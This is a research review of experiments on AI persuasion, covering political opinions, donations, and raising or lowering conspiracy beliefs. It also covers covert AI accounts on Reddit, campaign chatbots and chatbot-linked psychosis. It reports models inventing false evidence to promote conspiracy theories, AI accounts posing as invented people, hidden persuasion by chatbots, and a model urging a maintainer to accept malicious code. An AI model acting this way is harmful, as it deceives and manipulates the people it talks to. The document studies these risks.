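In the coaching, debaters spent eight hours using a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written. Their results improved slightly, but chance could explain the improvement. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

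The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This is good evidence that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, although it is easy to give away part of an unexpected £1.

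All the conversations were typed. The canvassers normally work face to face, where their manner and appearance may help them, so the experiments can't show that AI would persuade people better than canvassers do in person. The experiments also didn't test persuaders whom the participants already knew and trusted.

### Quantity of information

The AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7.

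The limit also cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those making more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was similarly associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of facts more directly by telling some models not to use them, which reduced the gap between the groups from 10.0 to about 4 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

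It is less clear why more claims should help. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. The experiment with the limited AI can't separate these explanations, because it reduced speed, length and the number of claims together.

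Chen, Kalla and Le's results are more mixed. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use information increased its effect from 17 to 20 percentage points, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that suggested an action, such as signing a petition, were more persuasive. The study didn't randomize these features, and a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced. Still, information is probably not the only thing that makes a model persuasive.

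The doorstep experiments seem to show the opposite, since stories changed people's views of immigrants and arguments alone did not. One difference is that a canvasser can't mention 37 facts in five minutes. Another is that a canvasser can describe a real friend or relative, and a chatbot has none. The effects of facts may also fade faster than those of stories, in which case a survey taken immediately would favour facts. No experiment has compared the two methods with the same persuaders, subjects and delay.

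When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model runs out of accurate evidence and starts making claims up. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. They also didn't make the AI much less persuasive, because participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't tell when their partner said something false.

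### What is left months later

Most experiments on AI and politics measure opinions only once after the conversation. Three sets of results go further.

| Study | Immediate effect | Delay | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | About 9 points | 1 month | 36–42% of the original |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Gap of 2.9 points | Over a month | About 26% of the original, not distinguishable from zero |
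| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), human persuaders | 7.3 points | 5–10 months | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations after talking to AI | 21 pence | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The American result is weaker than it appears. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect persisted after a month. Lin and colleagues reached this figure by checking whether the people whose answers moved most right after the conversation were also furthest from their original answers a month later. But suppose a voter who normally rates her preference at 50 carelessly clicks 40 in the first survey. If she answers 50 after the conversation and again a month later, she appears to have changed lastingly, even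 if the chatbot had no effect on her. Adjusting for people's first answers, as Lin and colleagues did, does not remove this problem. The 26% in the table comes from comparing the two randomly assigned groups. That method is safer, but the experiment was too small to show whether the remaining gap was real.

The September 2026 follow-up is the most informative because it ran for much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversation. About 14% of the AI's effect remained. Much less would have remained if the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, so the decay must have slowed. With the margin of error, the remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original. About three in ten of the original participants did not answer, and the researchers had not registered their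 plans for the follow-up in advance.

One conversation with an AI can therefore have a small, lasting effect on an opinion. With a standard deviation of 25 points, 1.9 points is about 0.08 SD. The effect of a doorstep conversation on views on immigration policy was also about 0.08 SD after four and a half months, so the AI's impressive immediate result did not lead to a much larger lasting change than canvassing. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and any increase in giving among those who had talked to the AI was no larger than chance could explain.

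### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Disclosure alone seems to offer little protection against persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result for written messages, even though many readers could not tell who had written them.

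A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, which said what it would argue for and told it to hide its aim. The shift in this group was only 6.3 points. Learning that the chatbot was supposed to hide something may have put people off, but a milder warning worked about as well in another study. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would take made no clear further difference.

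*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a model less persuasive after learning that it might be biased. Much of a chatbot's influence may therefore depend on people treating it as a neutral source. But suspicion does not remove the effect entirely. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still changed their views.

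Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not survey people again later, and neither did Orchinik and Rand. If people remember the chatbot's arguments but forget the warning, some of its protection could wear off, as in the sleeper effect.

### Weakly held opinions and values

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that AI is more persuasive on questions people have thought less about. They also ran an experiment with 500 people in Massachusetts before a vote there on legalising some psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without strong views on the measure, those whose chatbot argued for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued against it. The equivalent gap for Trump and Harris was 2.9 points. Most Americans had heard far more about Trump than about psychedelics, so a few new facts made less difference. The comparison is rough because the larger figure leaves out people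 with strong views. However, strong opponents of the measure also moved by 14.8 points compared with a control group.

The choice of questions in other experiments probably makes AI look more persuasive than it would be on an average political subject. The debaters in the 2026 experiments picked the positions they expected to argue most successfully, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. But Chen and colleagues also found large immediate effects on views about immigration and the minimum wage, which are familiar subjects to most Americans. It is unknown whether those effects last.

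The Massachusetts experiment also shows how far the change spread. Among people without strong views on the measure, the gap was 16.1 points for legalising psychedelics in general, 8.9 for legalising drugs as a whole, 5.3 for synthetic drugs and only 2.6 for cannabis, which could be due to chance. This pattern suggests that people learned something about psychedelics and applied it to drugs they knew little about, though a sample of 193 is too small to be sure. If the chatbot had made them care more about personal freedom, their views on cannabis should have moved too.

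None of these studies measured values. Their questions were about policies, candidates, parties and donations. The closest was a question in Orchinik and Rand's second experiment on whether the country would have fewer problems if people put more emphasis on traditional family ties. Tradition is one of Schwartz's ten values, but the question is about what would happen to the country, and someone could change their mind about that without caring any more or less about tradition. It was also one of 15 questions, of which each participant discussed only one, and participants weren't asked again after the day of the conversation.

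## Experiments in which AI challenges firmly held beliefs

In most of the political experiments, the researchers picked the questions, and participants may have had no firm view on them. A conspiracy theory that someone already believes is a harder test. Many psychologists have thought that evidence can't dislodge such theories because they meet a need, such as feeling in control or special.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

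Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summed up each answer in a sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept those who leaned towards believing the theory. Some then had three rounds of typed conversation in which the model argued against it, while a randomly chosen control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations lasted about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

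The model received each person's reasons before the conversation started. For example, someone might believe that explosives brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The model could reply that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. Believers' reasons vary a lot, so a general leaflet about the attacks might never mention this point.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both drops are about 20% of the original level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group crossed the midpoint from belief to disbelief, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Some of those who crossed may have ended only just below 50, the point labelled "uncertain".

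Costello and colleagues report these effects as 1.15 and 0.79 SD, which makes them look larger than they are. Every participant had started above 50, so their answers varied little, with an SD of only about 15 points. If the SD were 25 points, the same shifts would be 0.67 and 0.49 SD. The smaller one would then be about the same as AI's average effect on policy opinions in the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers.

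The change lasted unusually long. The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no measurable return towards the old belief. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. By comparison, GPT-4o's effect on political opinions shrank by more than half within a month. However, two months is less than the three needed to call a change durable.

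Participants' belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 points in the control group, and a gap of 5.3 points remained after two months. Coppock and Green's opinion pieces had no such effect on views on related subjects. The difference may arise because a person who finds that the evidence for one conspiracy theory was poor has reason to doubt similar evidence for another.

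The conversations had less effect on people who cared more about their theory. Belief fell by 5.8 points among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world. The participants were paid survey-takers who had agreed to take part. Costello and colleagues did not test committed believers who attend meetings or organise for a cause, and such people may refuse to talk to a debunking chatbot.

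### What the correction changed

*Science*, which published the article, later issued an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of a possible problem. According to Phelan's news release, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the participant screening rules were applied differently in the article and the published analysis, and an error in merging computer code added stray rows to the public data. The journal was evaluating the researchers' corrected results when it published the notice.

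In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original abstract, and the first experiment has 748 participants instead of 774. The average drop in belief is still about 20% and is still present after two months. More exact figures from the original article, such as the 16.8 points, may change slightly.

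New experiments are better reassurance than a reanalysis of the same data. In the Retraction Watch article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Members of the original team conducted most of the other follow-up studies.

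### Facts, values and fresh events

Several of these studies tested what makes the conversations work. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, and most versions worked. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. The team concludes from this research that the conversations work mainly because they present relevant facts and evidence.

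Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested more directly whether appealing to people's values adds to the effect of facts. They studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. One version of the AI tailored its information to each person's claims, and another also tailored its arguments to their values. Both versions reduced this belief, with no significant difference between them, so the AI could change what people believed about the election without appealing specifically to their values.

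*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with a language model about new conspiracy theories, when facts were still scarce. One experiment ran within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in the theories fell by about 7 points in each, roughly half as much as with older theories. Reading a list of the known facts had much less effect than the conversation. With little known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than with older theories, and more often advised people to wait for reliable information or asked what would change their minds.

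In follow-ups to these two experiments, participants answered questions about later events, with mixed results. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth. But the conversation about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. It did seem to lower general belief in conspiracies by 3.3 points a month later, though this result was barely significant.

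### Antisemitic beliefs and feelings towards Jews

A false belief about a group can support a prejudice, so correcting the belief might also reduce the prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, for instance that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. A second group talked to the model about working from home, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

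The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the warning alone. The warning made the researchers' preferred answer just as obvious, so participants' wish to please them explains little of the effect.

Feelings toward Jews changed much less. Participants rated how favourably they saw Jews from 0 to 100, and the conversation raised the average by only about 1 point, which chance could explain. Most participants had started at 50 or above, despite believing an antisemitic theory. Among the 266 who had started below 50, the conversation raised ratings by 7.3 points.

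About five weeks later, 896 of the 1,224 people answered again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect on belief remained, along with 53% of the effect on feelings among the 266. They used the same method as Lin and colleagues, which careless first answers can distort. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is safer, and this still showed an effect on belief. It showed no significant effect on feelings among people who were initially unfavourable, though that group was small. The evidence that the change in belief lasted five weeks is therefore good, but the evidence that the change in prejudice did is weak.

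This follow-up also makes the two-month result from the first study look less typical. Belief in the treated group averaged 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so most of the change had lasted. But belief in the control group had also fallen, which narrowed the gap between the groups, because people chosen for a high score on one day tend to score somewhat lower on another.

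### Making people believe a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. A model that was allowed to invent evidence then argued for or against the theory.

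Belief rose by 13.6 points when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points, but the fall was still 11.0 points.

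After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, this rose to 99%, and the participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". The correction reduced it to 10%, a reversal that a survey taken between the two conversations would have missed.

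The researchers corrected all participants immediately, as ethics required, so they could not test whether the false beliefs would last for weeks. Outside the laboratory, corrections usually come later, if at all, and rarely begin with an admission that the earlier speaker was lying.

The experiment is also one of the few to report how many people changed a great deal. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief by at least 40 points, while 7% of those who heard arguments in favour raised it by that much. The difference may partly reflect the scale, since belief started at 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise. No group had an unrelated conversation for comparison, so some of these large changes may be careless answers.

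Arguing for a theory changed what people would say in public less than arguing against it did. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, even with models that had raised private belief by more than 20.

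### Weakening confidence without strengthening it

AI may find it easier to weaken a political opinion than to strengthen it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people discussed a current issue, such as housing or immigration, with GPT-4. The model tried to strengthen their view or weaken it, or talked about something non-political. Attempts to weaken the view made people less confident in it, and this effect was still present up to 21 days later. Attempts to strengthen it had no detectable effect. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, apparently describe the same experiment and put the loss of confidence at about 4 percentage points.

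The conspiracy experiments, in which AI raised belief as much as it lowered it, may have come out differently because their participants started out unsure. Someone who is already 85% confident has little room to become more confident and has probably heard the main arguments for their own side, while some of the opposing arguments may be new to them. Someone at 50% could move either way. If this explanation is right, the asymmetry depends more on how confident people are at the start than on anything special about AI.

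It also matters for the fear that an AI could recruit people to a cause. Recruiting someone requires building a strong new conviction, which is more than making them slightly less sure of an old one. People who have not yet made up their minds have the most room to gain conviction.

### Moral judgements and values

Few experiments have used AI to challenge moral convictions. The boldest claim comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Fifty-three people judged moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a chatbot that did not. Their judgements shifted in the direction the persuasive chatbot argued for, whether stricter or more lenient, by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations (SD). Two weeks later the shifts were larger, at 1.04 to 2.07 SD. Participants did not realise that the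 chatbot had tried to persuade them.

These effects would be unusually large, several times those of the political chatbots. Effects also rarely grow after a conversation ends, and 53 people is a small sample.

The study also doesn't show a change in values, despite its title. If the chatbot had made someone care more about honesty, for example, their view of other scenarios involving honesty should have changed. But participants' judgements of the four scenarios they discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change, and neither did their views on punishment. Those scenarios may have involved different values, but the simpler explanation is that people changed their minds only about the cases where the chatbot tried to persuade them.

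Researchers have used chatbots modelled on deep canvassing to try to reduce prejudice against undocumented immigrants and transgender people, but each of these studies also concerns attitudes to a single group. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI tried to change how people rank general values, such as Schwartz's ten, and researchers measured that ranking again three months later.

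| Study | What the AI tried to change | Immediate effect | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | Belief in a chosen conspiracy theory | Down 16.8 points | No measurable decay at 2 months |
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic theory | Down 13.1 points | About half remained at 5 weeks |
| Rabb and colleagues, 266 people | Indirectly, unfavourable views of Jews | Up 7.3 points | No significant difference between groups at 5 weeks |
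| Costello and colleagues, recent events | Belief in a new conspiracy theory | Down about 7 points | Mixed effects on other beliefs at 1–2 months |
| Costello and colleagues, uncertain people | Belief in a conspiracy theory, upwards | Up 13.6 points | Reversed by immediate correction |
| Sevi and Mekik | Confidence in a political view, downwards | Down about 4 points | Still present at 10–21 days |
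| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Judgements of moral scenarios | 0.74–1.58 SD | 1.04–2.07 SD at 2 weeks |

### Why a belief can change when a value does not

A belief about an event often rests on a few claims, and a conversation can refute one of them. Someone who learns how heat weakens steel loses a reason to believe that explosives brought down the Twin Towers. They will probably find the next video making that argument less convincing, even if they have forgotten the chatbot. Most people around them also accept the ordinary explanation, so they face little pressure to return to the old belief.

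A ranking of values doesn't depend on facts the way factual beliefs do. A voter who puts security above equality has not made a factual mistake that an AI could correct. To change her ranking permanently, she would have to keep judging many different questions in a new way, while the people around her expect her to judge as she always has.

The antisemitism experiment offers some support for this distinction, because the same conversation lowered belief by 13 points but barely changed the average feeling towards Jews. The boundary isn't sharp, however, since beliefs that people considered central to their worldview were harder to change, and some of the conversations seem to have reduced a general readiness to believe in conspiracies. Thousands of people have discussed conspiracy theories with an AI, but hardly anyone has taken part in a comparable test on values.

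Facts might still change values, as they may have when Rokeach showed students an inconsistency in how they ranked their values. An AI that had read someone's account of their values could point out such an inconsistency in minutes, but no experiment seems to have tried this and followed people for as long as Rokeach did.

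## What happens outside the laboratory

Nearly everyone in the AI experiments described so far had signed up for a study, and most were paid to finish the conversation. In ordinary life, people can ignore a chatbot, change the subject or never mention politics to it. Evidence from these conditions is more limited, but it suggests that getting people to talk is often harder than persuading them once they do.

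### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest thing to a realistic test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

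Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (21 points), about ten times as much in SD terms. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

The explanation for the difference depends on how often people brought up the policy. Suppose only one person in ten did, and the hidden arguments moved each of them by 0.36 SD. The average across the group would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly the measured effect. The hidden arguments would then have been as persuasive as the open ones, but few people would have heard them. If everyone had discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that the hidden arguments barely worked. Both explanations may be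 partly right. Most people probably don't ask a chatbot about economic policy very often, and a chatbot that has to seem neutral can't list dozens of facts in favour of one side.

The small effect is also uncertain. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin, but the true effect could still be zero, or as large as the 0.08 SD that Kalla and Broockman found for doorstep conversations about immigrants.

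The large effect might not last. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, about 14% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after roughly ten months. If the same share of the 0.36 SD effect lasted, 0.05 SD would remain, only slightly more than the effect of the hidden arguments. Both figures concern an attitude to one policy, so they are weak evidence about whether a chatbot that people use every day could change their values.

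### Covert accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in any study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 34 AI accounts on the forum between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without revealing that an AI had written them.

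For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and then judged them in a tournament. The account posted the winner after a random delay, presumably to look human. Some replies drew on a model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an invented identity, such as a profession or a personal history, and 65% appealed to personal experience that no AI could have had.

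The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' paper was withdrawn before publication, so other researchers have had to work mainly from the comments.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, by the forum's own measure. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors had rated arguments by GPT-4o, one of the models used on Reddit, at only about the 78th percentile of human replies. Linch mentions accounts that posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, and argues that such lies make the study more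 realistic, because someone who used AI to manipulate people would probably lie too. Ethical rules keep most experiments from testing this.

Another advantage of the study is that the people on the forum were not paid and didn't know anyone was studying them, so they had no reason to give the answer a researcher wanted.

But a delta is weak evidence of lasting change. The people who post on this forum have asked others to change their view, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. They can award a delta for a small concession as well as for a complete change of mind. Someone who argues for lower inheritance tax might give a delta to a person who points out an awkward exception, and still vote as before. Posters also award deltas in public, on a forum that values open-mindedness, and nobody asked them weeks later what they believed.

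The ranking is also hard to interpret because it reflects how often an account won deltas, not how much it changed anyone's view. Many human users write quick replies, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts, so even a very high rank would not show that the AI was more persuasive than a skilled human who was trying hard.

### How few people reply

Political campaigns have started using chatbots to text voters, but few voters reply. In Wisconsin, a group supporting state supreme court candidate Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to contact voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million voters and over 10,000 replied.

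Firms that sell these services give somewhat higher figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political said about 5–10% of people reply, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, roughly one for every 100 texts. Both statements could be true if each voter received several texts.

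A lower figure, the most widely quoted from the 2026 midterm elections, comes from one campaign, which said that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes this from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

Even an offer of money drew few people into talking about politics with an AI. Researchers at Yale advertised on Facebook that they would pay people a dollar to do so. The advertisement reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*.

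| Attempt | People or messages | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts to undecided voters in Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% of texts |
| Midterm campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not given | Some reply | 1.7% |
| Yale's Facebook advertisement | 8,000 people | 73 exchanged at least two rounds | About 0.9% |

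These rates greatly reduce the number of people a campaign can persuade. Suppose it texts 10,000 voters, 1.7% of them reply, and 15% of those stay long enough for a real discussion. If the chatbot wins over 19% of this last group, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, the campaign gains about five supporters:

10,000 × 0.017 × 0.15 × 0.19 ≈ 5

The true number could be lower, because some people who reply already support the candidate and because the effect of a conversation shrinks over time. It could be higher if people who stop after two or three texts also change their minds.

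Texting is cheap, however, so a campaign may be satisfied with five supporters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only the second. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the framework's estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. AI therefore keeps an advantage despite the low response rates, but it is a modest saving rather than a new kind of power. Changing people's minds for good would cost more per voter with either method.

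Contacting people this way could also put them off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a survey experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom in which participants imagined that a human campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them about an issue. It describes separate penalties for trying to persuade people and for using AI, so a campaign might lose some goodwill among the many voters who never reply.

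### Why experiments and elections seem to disagree

Tadepalli, Simon and Linch all accept that AI is highly persuasive in experiments, including those in which it beat expert humans, but they doubt that this gives it much influence elsewhere. Simon thinks persuasion is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. David Rand, who helped run several of the best-known experiments, similarly says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people to engage with a bot at all is a high bar.

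Linch defines persuasion more broadly than most experiments do, to include building relationships, deceiving people and shaping what whole groups believe. By that standard, Linch guesses that current AI ranks between an average person and an average professional. The experiments suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world.

Tadepalli makes the strongest claim, that there is no evidence of effective AI persuasion in politics or on social media. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and did badly. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, the polls would have partly missed a late swing to the Republicans. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

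This is weak evidence about chatbots. The AI-generated advertisements were fixed messages, and the experiments found that conversations were more persuasive. Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so the Republicans might have done even worse without them. If chatbots gained a campaign five supporters for every 10,000 voters it texted, the effect would be 0.05 percentage points, far too small to notice beside a four-point error in the polls.

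Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations had strong motives and few scruples, so their failure suggests that producing content is not the main obstacle. But the report dates from 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. A low score also means that few people saw the material, not that it failed to persuade those who did.

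Others reply that persuaders don't always have to seek an audience. According to the *Science* feature that Huxiu summarises, many people already ask chatbots about the news. In one experiment it describes, an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose that one. Someone who asks a chatbot what to read or talks to an AI companion every evening has already given it their attention, so a company that controlled a popular chatbot would not depend on a 1.7% response rate to reach people.

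The eight-week experiment is partial evidence against this argument. Its participants were already using the chatbot, yet it had little effect on their opinions. But that chatbot waited for one subject to come up naturally. A less cautious one could raise the subject itself, though users might notice and stop trusting it. People's choice of book is also much easier to influence than their political opinions, because most people have no settled view about two books they haven't read.

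A second reply is that totals can't show whether AI has strongly influenced a few people. If chatbots had completely changed the politics of 1,000 people in a country with 100 million voters, they would have converted 0.001% of the electorate, too few to detect in polls or election results. Some scenarios that worry AI researchers require only one convert in the right job. Tadepalli's argument concerns mass persuasion, so it doesn't address them. As with small averages in experiments, though, the fact that totals could hide such conversions isn't evidence that they happen.

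AI has reportedly been used on chosen targets. The British AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions state-linked groups that used AI to create false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremists who used it to expand their recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The institute adds that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

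### Delusions linked to chatbots

The most extreme changes reported among chatbot users are psychotic delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite strong evidence against them. Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis", but that isn't a diagnosis. The term covers people whose illness began while they were using a chatbot, people whose existing illness got worse, and sometimes people who merely had delusions about AI.

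Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tried to count such cases, according to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about their study. They searched 578,058 records for words related to AI, narrowed the results to people with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read the remaining records. They identified 73 patients this way and judged that chatbot use was linked to the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, and 17 had used chatbots in ordinary ways.

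The 28 cases were 0.013% of the 215,712 people the hospital treated for mental health problems between December 2022 and April 2026, or about one in 7,700. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the chatbot made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the cases and was itself the subject of the delusion in 21%. Lee reports that it seemed to set off new symptoms in three people.

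The true number is probably higher, because doctors rarely used to ask patients about chatbots. The 0.013% is also a share of psychiatric patients at one hospital, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, so it can't be applied to all chatbot users. The researchers classified the cases with a rating system that nobody has clinically validated, and hospital records can't prove that the chatbot caused anything.

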